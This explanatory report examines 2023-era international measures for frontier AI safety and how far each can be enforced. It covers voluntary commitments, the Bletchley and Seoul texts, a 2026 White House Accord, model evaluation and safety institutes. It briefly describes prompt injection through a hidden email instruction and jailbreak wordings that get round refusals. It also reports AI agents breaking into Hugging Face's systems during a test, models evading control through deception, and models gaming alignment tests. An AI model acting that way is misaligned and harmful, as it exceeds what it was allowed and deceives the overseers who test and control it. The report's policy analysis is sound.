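# International measures for frontier AI safety proposed in 2023, and how far each can be enforced

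## The 2023 proposals and what makes a measure enforceable

In 2023 governments, AI companies and researchers proposed international measures to make the most advanced AI systems safe. These ranged from voluntary codes, shared testing standards and information exchange to licences, trade restrictions, monitoring of computing power, international agencies and treaties. They vary greatly in enforceability, meaning how far other parties can detect a breach, prove it and penalise whoever committed it.

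### Frontier AI

Most of the proposals concern what their supporters call frontier AI. Many share a definition from *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a July white paper whose 24 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. *Frontier AI Regulation* defines frontier AI models as highly capable foundation models that could have dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety. Developers train foundation models on broad data, and others can adapt them to many tasks; the language models behind chatbots are a familiar example. The paper's examples of dangerous capabilities include helping a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, producing highly persuasive disinformation tailored to each reader, mounting cyberattacks of unprecedented power, and evading human control through deception.

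The definition says "could" because many of the precautions that the group wanted come before anyone knows what a model can do, so it has to cover models that merely might be dangerous. In mid-2023 the group did not think that any deployed model met the definition, but they thought regulators should assume that the next generation might. They left out narrow systems, such as a program built only to find toxic molecules, because the developer's intent is easier to establish there and more targeted laws can deal with them. They suggested using the amount of computing used in training as a first way to identify frontier models, and mentioned 10<sup>26</sup> floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic), perhaps more than any developer had then used. They also conceded that their definition was too imprecise for a regulation. This is a serious gap for enforcement, because nobody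 can prove a breach of a rule without first proving that the rule covers the model.

Anderljung and colleagues named three problems that make such models hard to regulate. One is that capabilities arrive unexpectedly. A model's general performance improves smoothly with more computing and data, but particular skills, such as modular arithmetic and answering questions in Farsi, have appeared quite suddenly. (Researchers dispute how much of this suddenness is real and how much comes from the way tests measure skills.) No developer can test for every task, and users keep finding new abilities after release. For example, they discovered that telling a model to reason step by step improved its answers.

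Safe deployment is another problem. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users find wordings that get round the refusal. An attacker can also hide instructions in an email, so that an AI assistant reading it sends the owner's data to the attacker.

The last is proliferation. In 2023 a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars to create and vastly less to run, so far more people could misuse one than could build one. In February 2023 Meta gave researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model (the numbers that make up the trained model). Within a week, users had posted them on several websites, against the terms of access. A month later a group at Stanford University spent less than $600 adapting LLaMA to imitate ChatGPT. Meta had a clear rule and plain evidence of a breach, but enforcing the rule could not bring the weights back.

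### Why national rules looked insufficient

Two papers from the summer of 2023 argued that it would not be enough for a government to regulate the companies on its own territory. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) pointed out that people use AI products across borders and that accidents and misuse have effects across borders too, so a state that regulates well at home may still fail to protect its own population. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) gave three examples: a thief can copy a trained model exactly and send it anywhere, someone could release a pathogen far from where they designed it with AI, and a campaign of fraudulent emails can target any country.

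Both groups also made an argument about competition. Ho and colleagues observed that opponents of AI regulation were already appealing to national competitiveness, and expected the pressure to grow as the technology improved. Trager and colleagues wrote that if a state believes lax rules will give its companies an edge, other states may loosen theirs in response, in a "race to the bottom". The need for enforcement rests mainly on this argument. Use and harm across borders show that lax rules in one country create problems for others, but fear of being undercut explains why countries would fail to tighten their rules once they saw the danger.

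It was only a prediction about AI, though, and Trager and colleagues saw pressures in the other direction. Companies under strict rules tend to lobby for the same rules abroad; scholars think this helped win American industry's support for the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out ozone-destroying chemicals. AI companies also have reason to fear a disaster at a careless rival, since the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima set back the whole nuclear power industry. The group proposed a common minimum standard for threats to public safety and left privacy and other contested values to each country. They set military AI aside because arms control is slow and often fails.

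### From the pause letter to Bletchley

The public argument began on 22 March 2023 with the Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It called for a "verifiable" halt of at least six months in training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 but, as Fortune (2023) noted, did not explain how anyone would verify it.

On 16 May Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed licensing to a US Senate subcommittee. According to Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence*, he said he would create an agency to license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and to take the licence away from those who fell short. DW's *ChatGPT chief urges AI regulation in US Senate testimony* reported that he thought the United States should go first, but that "to be effective we do need something global". OpenAI's *Governance of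 superintelligence* (2023), which Altman and two colleagues published on 22 May, argued that the world would eventually need a counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civil nuclear sites, with power to inspect and restrict the largest AI projects. Altman's enthusiasm for licensing had faded two years later, when he asked the Senate for regulation that "does not slow us down", a change that Fortune (2025) contrasted with his earlier testimony.

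The United Kingdom announced on 7 June 2023 that it would host a summit on AI safety. In July the White House obtained voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, and Anderljung's and Ho's groups published their white papers. On 18 July António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, addressed the Security Council on AI. He was also convening a board of experts to suggest options for governing it. In August Trager and colleagues proposed an international organisation that would certify countries' regulation of AI. At the end of October the G7 countries published a code of conduct for developers, and President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI.

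The summit took place on 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park in England, with about 150 representatives of governments, companies, universities and civil society. On the first day, 28 countries and the European Union agreed to the Bletchley Declaration. The countries included both the United States and China, as well as India, Brazil, Kenya and Saudi Arabia. New Zealand joined in October 2024.

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023) defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day, along with some narrow systems, which Anderljung and colleagues leave out. The governments acknowledge a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They "resolve" to cooperate on identifying shared risks and building a scientific understanding of them, and on developing policies in their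 own countries, which "may differ based on national circumstances". They also promise to support an international network of safety research, and they encourage developers to be transparent about how they measure and reduce dangerous capabilities.

The Declaration is a political statement that imposes no legal duties and provides for no inspectors or penalties. Its only promise that an outsider could check was to meet again in 2024, which the governments did in Seoul. The UK Government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records that several participants suggested voluntary commitments would need a legal footing "in due course". On the second day, a smaller group of governments, without China, agreed with leading companies on a plan for testing new models. A roundtable chaired by the Singaporean minister Josephine Teo even considered a pause in some frontier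 development. According to the UK Government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), its members added that any such step would depend on compliance and on whether governments could stop bad actors from getting round it.

### What enforcement requires

Enforcing a measure requires four things. The measure must set a standard definite enough to check. Somebody must be able to detect a breach. Somebody, perhaps a different body, must have jurisdiction, or legal authority, over the party that committed it. And that body must be able to impose a sanction, such as a fine, the withdrawal of a licence or exclusion from a market.

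Anderljung and colleagues proposed much the same, calling for safety standards, ways for regulators to see what developers are doing, and a supervisor that can punish non-compliance. But they mainly had the United States in mind, and jurisdiction is the easy part of enforcement within one country. Altman's licensing agency would have had jurisdiction over every developer in America but none in China. The political scientist Kenneth Oye (1985) wrote in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* that "no international sovereign stands ready to enforce" the terms of an agreement between states.

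Having all four parts still does not guarantee that anyone obeys. For that, the sanction has to outweigh the temptation. The textbook condition is that a party complies when

B < p × q × S

where B is what the party gains from a breach, p is the chance that others establish the breach, q is the chance that a sanction follows once they have, and S is what the sanction costs the offender. The right-hand side is the expected cost of cheating.

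In an invented example, a developer gains 100 by skipping a required safety test, the penalty is 1,000, and the regulator has a one in two chance of establishing the breach (p = 0.5). If the regulator then imposes the penalty only one time in ten (q = 0.1), the expected cost is 0.5 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 50, and the developer still profits. If it does so three times in ten, the expected cost is 150, and the developer loses by skipping the test. The developer breaks even at q = 0.2. With q at 0.1, even certain detection (p = 1) would raise the expected cost only to 100, the same as the developer's gain. Because the three factors multiply, excellent monitoring deters nobody if the regulator is unwilling to punish breaches, and neither does a huge fine if the regulator can never prove them.

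Work on international AI agreements has concentrated on p, the probability that a violation is detected. Monitoring and verification both raise it. Monitoring is the routine collection of information about what a company or state is doing, while verification means checking a specific claim of compliance in a way that a distrustful party can accept. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) surveys tools for verification but leaves enforcement outside its scope. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a later overview of ways to detect violations, also leaves open what response would follow detection and what would make that response a deterrent. It warns that legal, commercial and sovereignty obstacles may limit detection before technical ones do.

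S is also a problem between states, because the sanction is often retaliation. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes an agreement in which states use features built into AI chips to show one another that they are complying. The chips would not punish a state that cheated. Other states would have to retaliate by other means, probably by ceasing to comply themselves, which would put everyone in more danger. S may be large, but retaliating would also hurt the states that did it, and a state considering cheating can guess that they may hold back, which lowers q.

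### Harmonisation and restraint

How much enforcement a measure needs depends on the size of B, which is below zero for some measures. The political scientist Arthur Stein (1982), in *Coordination and collaboration*, distinguished two situations in which states gain by deciding jointly. In coordination, the parties want above all to avoid a clash, and once they settle on a convention, nobody gains by departing from it. For example, a driver who runs a red light risks an immediate crash, whether or not police are present. In collaboration, each party gains by cheating, so the agreement needs ways to detect cheating and secure compliance. For AI, harmonisation is a coordination problem and restraint is a collaboration problem.

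Two examples, again with invented numbers, show the difference. Suppose two countries each earn 300 when they accept the same format for safety reports and 200 when their formats differ. A country that drops the common format loses 100, so B is minus 100 and the condition holds without inspections or fines. Now suppose both countries agree to hold back models that fail a safety test. If both comply, each gets 300. If only one breaks the rule, it gets 400 and the other gets 50. If both break it, each gets 150. Breaking the rule brings a country an extra 100 whatever the other does, so both break it and get 150 instead of 300. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and it is a simple version of the race to the bottom.

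Good intentions are a poor safeguard when a measure requires restraint. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) stresses that even well-meaning developers and states face competitive pressure. For some risks, a party that complies alone may put itself at a disadvantage while doing little to make anyone safer.

Many AI measures involve both harmonisation and restraint. Agreeing on how to test whether a model can help someone make bioweapons is largely harmonisation, because developers save the expense of meeting several sets of rules and regulators can rely on one another's results. Agreeing not to release a model that fails the test is restraint. The Bletchley Declaration is almost entirely harmonisation, which probably helps explain why the United States and China could both accept it.

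Even without a world government, parties that deal with each other repeatedly may show restraint, because each may expect the others' retaliation to outweigh what it would gain by cheating. Stein doubted that this happens often between states. It requires dealings with no foreseeable end, whereas states worry about their survival, and the stakes are usually so high that fear of exploitation leads them to defect unless they have a formal agreement. Oye was more hopeful, and thought that states could realise common interests through tacit cooperation, negotiation and shared institutions. For frontier AI, the effect of retaliation depends largely on how governments expect the competition to unfold. A government that thinks the first country to build a sufficiently powerful system will win outright has much less to lose from later retaliation than one that expects a long contest with many rounds.

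### What the condition leaves out

The formula assumes that a company or a state is a single decision-maker that cares only about B and S. The formula can partly account for reputation. Customers, employees or allies may abandon a party that breaks its word, so a measure without legal force may still carry some penalty. The size of that penalty depends on whether anyone notices the breach and cares about it.

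The threat of a penalty does not fully explain compliance, because domestic politics also matters. The people who decide whether to comply are often not the ones who would suffer the consequences of a breach. A government may follow an international rule because its own companies already bear the cost and want foreign rivals to bear it too, even when a breach abroad would go unpunished. It may also protect a leading domestic company from a penalty that national law prescribes.

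Honest mistakes are a particular problem with frontier AI because models can have unexpected capabilities. A developer that does not know what its model can do may break a rule without weighing the gain against the penalty, and a bigger fine will help only if it makes the developer test more carefully. Inspectors make mistakes too. Let f be the chance that they wrongly find a complying party in breach. A complying party then faces an expected penalty of f × q × S, and the condition becomes B < (p − f) × q × S. For the stricter regulator, with q = 0.3, an f of 0.2 lowers the right-hand side from 150 to 90, which is less than B, so the breach is profitable.

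Timing is also missing, because a sanction comes after the breach, which is sometimes too late. A fine cannot retrieve a model whose weights are already on the internet, and it may not deter a terrorist group at all. This explains the interest at Bletchley in "gates" that a model would have to pass before its developer could deploy it, with a presumption in certain circumstances that a model is dangerous until somebody proves it safe.

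## Voluntary commitments and codes of conduct

A voluntary commitment is a safety promise that a company makes although the law does not require it. Typically, officials and companies agree on a short list of promises, and each company then publishes policies or reports on how it is carrying them out. Journalists, researchers, customers and investors can compare the promises with what the company does. If they find a breach, they can embarrass the company, buy from a rival or sell their shares, but they cannot order it to comply.

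Consumer-protection law sometimes adds a legal penalty for breaking a voluntary commitment. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive their customers, and it has long treated broken privacy promises as deception. Facebook accepted an FTC order over its privacy claims in 2012, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating it. Enforcement is slow because the FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deception of this kind, only for breaking a later order. The FTC also has to show that the company's statement was misleading and likely to influence customers, which is hard when the company has promised only to advance safety research.

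### The texts of 2023

On 21 July 2023 the White House announced eight commitments by seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies promised to have staff and outsiders attack their models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), and to share information about risks with governments and one another. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights from thieves and disloyal staff, and to reward outsiders who reported vulnerabilities. The remaining commitments were to develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images, report publicly on what their models could and could not do, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

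*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) notes that the July commitments covered only models more powerful overall than any yet released, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, so they applied to no model then on the market. In September the White House changed the point of comparison to each company's own most advanced model. Without that change, a company well behind the leaders could have signed without ever building a model that the commitments covered. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025 but did not undo the commitments.

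The British government went into more detail in *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety*, published on 27 October 2023, days before the Bletchley summit. The paper describes nine kinds of safety practice. Most resemble those on the White House list, but the paper also covers monitoring for misuse, checks on training data, and "responsible capability scaling", in which a developer decides in advance which dangerous capabilities would call for which precautions, and what it will do if the precautions are not ready. The government presented these as emerging practices, not requirements.

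The UK government had also asked the leading companies to publish their safety policies before the summit, and Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among those that did. Anthropic had already published a scaling policy in September, which sorted models into safety levels loosely based on the levels that laboratories use for handling dangerous germs. Anthropic promised to pause training if a model was about to reach a level for which it had not yet prepared the security and other safeguards. Pausing would put Anthropic at a disadvantage if its rivals carried on, and the company could change the policy because it had written it itself.

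On 30 October the G7 countries published the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*. Its 11 points for developers include assessing and reducing risks throughout a model's life, watching for incidents after release, publishing reports on capabilities and limitations, securing their systems, supporting technical standards, and protecting personal data and intellectual property. Governments wrote and endorsed the code, but companies did not sign up to it as they had to the White House list, so anyone accusing a developer of a breach would first have had to show that it had accepted the code.

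### Seoul and the OECD reports

The second AI safety summit, in Seoul, produced a more demanding text, the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments*. Sixteen companies agreed to it on 21 May 2024, and four more joined later. The first 16 included several from outside the United States, such as Zhipu AI from China, Mistral AI from France, Samsung from South Korea and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates.

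Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds, the levels of risk that the company would consider intolerable unless reduced. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary, signatories also agree not to develop models whose risk they cannot keep to an acceptable level. Other parties, including governments, may help to set the thresholds, but the company decides. A company that set its thresholds very high could technically keep its promise without ever holding back a model. Companies may also withhold details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information.

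Outsiders could check whether companies had met the Paris deadline. By March 2025 the evaluation group METR had found published frameworks from 12 of the 20 signatories, not including Mistral, Samsung and Zhipu. One of the 12, Elon Musk's company xAI, had published only a draft, which applied to future systems it was not yet developing. xAI said it would finish the document within three months, missed that date in May and published a final version in August. Observers noticed the missing frameworks and the delay, but nobody had the power to impose a penalty.

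Unclear wording can make it hard to tell whether a company has broken a voluntary commitment. In March 2025 Google made its Gemini 2.5 Pro model available to the public, but it published a safety report only some weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul promises. Google replied that it was meeting its public commitments. It had called the March version experimental, and the Seoul text left unclear whether an experimental release required a report.

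In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework to allow itself to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI at least stated this condition openly and said that it would first confirm that the risks had changed. But if several developers adopt the same clause, they face a prisoner's dilemma in which one careless company can lead all the others to relax their requirements.

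The G7 code had no means of checking compliance until February 2025, when the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, launched a questionnaire in which developers can report how they apply the code. Thirteen companies had already pledged to answer it, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Japanese firms such as Fujitsu, NEC and NTT. Meta and xAI were not among them. By September 2025 the OECD had 20 responses to analyse.

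Each company's answers to the OECD describe who reviews risks, what kinds of tests it runs and how it handles incidents. The OECD publishes the answers but does not verify them, and companies answer mostly in free text about the organisation as a whole. A reader can learn that a company red-teams its models, but usually not how a particular model performed or whether the company delayed a release as a result. Two companies' reports can also describe the same promise quite differently. The reporting helps developers and governments compare practices, which is a benefit of harmonisation, but it is a poor way to catch a company that is cheating.

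### How well companies kept the White House promises

Wang and colleagues made the most systematic attempt to find out whether companies kept the White House commitments. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the text's own words, and applied them to all 16 companies, which gave 480 judgements. They searched what each company had published up to 31 December 2024, supplementing this with an AI search tool, and excluded leaks and press reports. A company scored one point for each indicator its own documents showed it had met, and zero if the researchers found no adequate evidence.

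The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), and Apple scored lowest with 13%. Companies did worst on the commitment to protect model weights, averaging 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but its scores for individual companies fit the lower figure.) The second-lowest average was 34%, for rewarding outside reports of vulnerabilities. The highest was 92%, for marking AI-generated content, partly because companies that made no audio or image models received the points automatically. The eight companies that did make them averaged 84%.

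The results for single indicators were more uneven still:

| What the company promised | Companies meeting it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report a model's capabilities | 16 |
| Join a forum or other mechanism for sharing information | 16 |
| Report uses for which a model is unsuitable | 15 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Share information with governments | 2 |
| Red-team for all the risks named in the text | 2 |
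| Empower trust and safety teams | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

These scores measure what companies disclosed better than what they did. The companies had promised to publish evidence only under the commitment on public reporting, and they have good reasons not to describe in detail how they guard model weights. Some companies that scored zero may therefore have decent security. Other scores may be too high, because the researchers gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other behaviour conflicted with them. Meta got its point for protecting children through its work with child-safety organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse.

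The companies' behavior partly fits the condition for compliance in the previous section. Every company reports its models' capabilities, which also advertises them, and Wang and colleagues remark that the market clearly rewards this. Giving a government non-public information brings no such reward, and only OpenAI and Anthropic did it, through agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests models. But the condition does not explain why eight companies showed no evidence of a reward scheme for reporting vulnerabilities, since such schemes are fairly cheap and work better when more people know about them.

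Vagueness was another obstacle. Two of the researchers scored every item independently and disagreed on almost a quarter of them, often because they read the wording differently. Public pressure can do little to enforce a commitment if people with the same documents cannot agree on whether the company kept it.

The scores also don't show that the promises changed what the companies did. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that joined in September 2023. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already matched the commitments better. They recommend that signatories report after six months on the steps they took for each commitment, to separate the effect of a promise from what a company would have done anyway. The White House did not set up such reporting, or any other way to monitor the promises, in 2023.

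OpenAI's later record is a reason to be cautious about even the highest score. In July 2026, its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. According to a New York Times investigation described in Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the company had ignored staff concerns about its models' cybersecurity months earlier. The scoring ended in 2024 and used only what the company chose to publish, so it could not have picked up such internal warnings.

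### The White House Accord of 2026

The break-in was one of several that summer, and some AI company leaders began to call for slower development. On 29 September 2026, Trump met the heads of the main American developers and signed a short statement of principles, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with six of them.

The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which the White House later listed under the name of its parent company, SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, both among the first signatories in 2023, did not sign, nor did any foreign developer. The accord covers less than its title suggests. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI.

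The Accord, formally headed "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", sets out four layers of checks, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes at length. First, the company puts in place internal controls to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment. These controls cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should also ensure that models do not hack into systems or use them in unintended ways. Second, an internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls. Fourth, an independent committee of the board of directors oversees the arrangement and receives reports from the internal team and the auditor.

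Companies on American stock exchanges have long had a similar arrangement for their accounts, with internal controls, an outside auditor paid by the company, and an audit committee of directors. Accountants, however, work to published standards. After Arthur Andersen's audits failed to expose the fraud at Enron, Congress also created a public board in 2002 to inspect and discipline auditors. The Accord has no equivalent board.

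The agreement has no other enforcer either. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Duball reports that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism, and that Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". Trump also argued that models so complex are very hard for outsiders to get into. He named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with misuse, but not the FTC, which is best placed to treat a broken promise as deception.

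The administration has since expanded its role. In October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the FTC (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The task force told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Its leaders run agencies with considerable powers, so companies have some reason to comply, but whether a breach has consequences depends on what the administration of the day wants.

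The original text also had no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates that the companies and the task force agreed to on 3 December 2026. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place. The promise about the board is weaker, as each company "will aim to" have its committee meet by the end of January to review compliance (White House, quoted in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*).

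The order of these dates is awkward, because the auditor is due a month before the internal standards against which it might judge the company. Stan adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. On New Year's Day, a journalist will be able to check whether each company has met its deadline by asking for the name of its auditor. Judging the quality of the audit will be much harder. An auditor that depends on the company for its fee, and perhaps for next year's contract, has a reason to be lenient.

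### What voluntary texts have achieved

Supporters of voluntary texts can fairly point to their speed. The White House obtained its first commitments about two months after Altman's Senate testimony, whereas the EU's AI Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force. The Accord came less than three months after the Hugging Face break-in. So far, though, this speed has mostly produced faster announcements, because the companies took another two months after the Accord to agree on dates, and the first audits still have no deadline.

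There is better evidence that companies and governments learned something. A legislature writing rules in July 2023 would have had to guess what a sensible safety framework contained. By 2025 METR could compare a dozen real ones and find common elements, such as capability thresholds, security for model weights and conditions for halting development. This learning depends on publication, which officials do not always allow. In August 2026 the US government and leading developers agreed on a voluntary framework for frontier models, but Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the government did not publish it. Smaller developers were unhappy about this, and outsiders can hardly hold a company to a framework they have not seen.

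Voluntary texts have also served as drafts for law. California, New York and Illinois have made the promise to publish a safety framework a legal duty, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers much of the same ground as the Seoul commitments. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, presented the Accord as a similar first step, telling reporters that "this is a start". But a promise can also take the place of a law. Duball describes the Accord as a stopgap for federal legislation that Trump continues to oppose, and a Senate bill on AI was blocked on the day of the signing. The companies' existing efforts did not reassure the lawmakers behind the leading state laws, who called the summer's incidents a "warning shot" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026).

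Opinion on the Accord does not divide neatly between supporters and opponents of regulation. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considers the Accord in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the harm. The think tank Third Way, in *Check Before Launch*, accepts that most developers are responsible and cooperative but argues that voluntary government review of new models "is not a durable solution".

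The companies' behaviour supports the critics most where a promise would require restraint. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all said that AI development needed to slow down. Huamani and Chan (2026) observed in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that any of these companies could in theory have slowed its own work at any time, but that competition, the pursuit of profit and Trump's opposition stood in the way. The industry's proposals relied on companies acting together and, to some extent, on government regulation. Microsoft went further in December, calling in *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) for compulsory government testing of the most advanced models before release.

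## Evaluation standards and outside testing of models

Before a government can make testing compulsory, as Microsoft wants, it needs a reliable test and must decide which results should stop a release. An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. Developers already run many evaluations on their own models. In 2023 researchers and governments proposed that outsiders should test the most advanced models too, and that the results should affect whether a company trains or releases them.

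*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) was the most detailed proposal. Its 21 authors included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. It concentrated on harms as large as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It proposed testing models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, and separately testing their alignment, to see whether they tend to use those capabilities harmfully. As a rule of thumb, developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm in the hands of a criminal or if its alignment failed.

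### From a threat to a decision

Testing starts with a specific threat. A tester might ask whether a model could help someone with a biology degree but no laboratory experience grow a particular virus, because "helps with bioweapons" is too vague to test.

The tester then needs a safe task that stands in for the threat. The tester can ask the model why a laboratory procedure has failed, or measure how much the model adds by having two groups of volunteers plan a harmless procedure, one with the model and one with only the internet. Anderljung and colleagues thought that a capability should count as dangerous only if access to the model significantly increases the risk compared with what people could do without it.

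Testers then try to draw out everything the model can do, a step called elicitation. Because a model may refuse questions it could answer, they often work with a version that has fewer safeguards. They also give it tools such as a web browser, try many instructions, and sometimes train it further on similar tasks.

Someone also has to choose a threshold, the result that counts as too dangerous. The threshold means little without rules for the test. If a model answers a hard question correctly in 5% of attempts and the threshold is 20%, a tester who allows one attempt records 5%, and the model passes. If the tester allows ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one correct answer is 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 40%, and the same model fails. The 40% figure is the relevant one for an attacker who can recognise a correct answer.

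Finally, the result needs a consequence. Shevlane and colleagues suggested that worrying results should lead a developer to delay or pause training, change its training methods, or build a smaller model. They thought that a regulator or outside auditor might eventually have to approve risky training runs. Anderljung and colleagues proposed minimum safety standards that concentrate on release. Developers would assess each model's risks, bring in outside experts, and follow set rules for release according to the level of risk:

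| Assessed risk to public safety | Example | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| No severe risk | A chatbot that answers elementary-school questions about biology | Releases it without extra restrictions |
| No severe risk found, but much uncertainty | An assistant that can digest the scientific literature but has no new insights | Keeps the weights from high-risk parties and monitors use, perhaps for 12 months |
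| Some severe risks, some safe uses | An assistant that helps design vaccines but could also predict which pathogens would escape them | Checks who its customers are, bans some uses and monitors the rest |
| Severe risks that safeguards cannot reliably reduce | An assistant that can design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture | Withholds it, protects it from theft and considers deleting it |

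The developer would run a lighter assessment before any large update and at regular intervals, such as every three months, because users keep finding ways to get more out of a released model.

### Standards for tests and standards for results

Frontier AI standards need both a method for testing models and a limit on what results are acceptable, just as water standards need both a method for measuring lead and a legal limit on how much is allowed. Common methods for testing frontier AI partly exist, but there is hardly any agreement on limits.

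The British government's testing institute published its testing software, Inspect, in May 2024 so that others could run the same tests in the same way. Developers and institutes also share many public tests of hacking and scientific knowledge. But each company sets its own limits under the Seoul commitments. The levels in the table above also depend on what counts as "severe", so two governments could get the same score on the same test and still disagree about whether to allow the model.

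Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that nobody has a settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has taught the models to game them. Cotra, who works at METR, thinks the industry will probably need shared standards enforced across companies and countries. But she argues that outside investigators should first produce much more evidence, because companies' current safety claims are too imprecise to verify.

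Formal standards bodies have moved slowly. In December 2023 the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages AI. A company can be certified under it, but certification covers the company's procedures and not whether a particular model is dangerous. In May 2023 the European Commission gave the European standards bodies until April 2025 to write standards supporting the AI Act, and they missed the deadline. Those standards mainly concern AI in sensitive uses such as hiring and medical devices. International standards commonly take about three years to write, and a leading developer may release several generations of models in that time.

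### What governments and companies agreed at Bletchley

On 2 November 2023, ten countries, the European Union and a group of leading developers agreed on how to divide the work of testing. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), developers are responsible for devising and carrying out safety tests and for finding technical ways to reduce risks. Governments recognise an "increasing role" in ensuring that outsiders evaluate the frontier models developed in their countries, before and after release. The tests should cover national security, the safety of the population and serious harms to society.

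The governments also plan to invest in their own testing capacity, exchange staff and work towards shared methods, with shared standards to follow "in due course". They plan to share results with other countries where the developer will release the model, if they can do so safely and securely.

Companies did not promise to give a tester access to any particular model or to wait for the results before releasing it, and the participants did not name a result that would stop a release. The statement also leaves most countries dependent on a few others, because the government of the country where a model is developed takes the lead in having it tested. Almost all the companies present were American, so countries such as Australia and Italy would mostly have to wait for the United States to share its findings.

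### The institutes and their network

The United Kingdom set up a Frontier AI Taskforce in April 2023 with an initial £100 million, and turned it into the AI Safety Institute at the summit. It has been called the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) since February 2025. In its first two years or so, UK AISI studied more than 30 frontier systems, including their abilities in hacking, chemistry and biology.

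The United States announced its own institute that week, as part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, but gave it only $10 million in March 2024. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and also asked it to guard American technology against burdensome foreign regulation. In October 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Neither the British nor the American institute has a general power to forbid a release.

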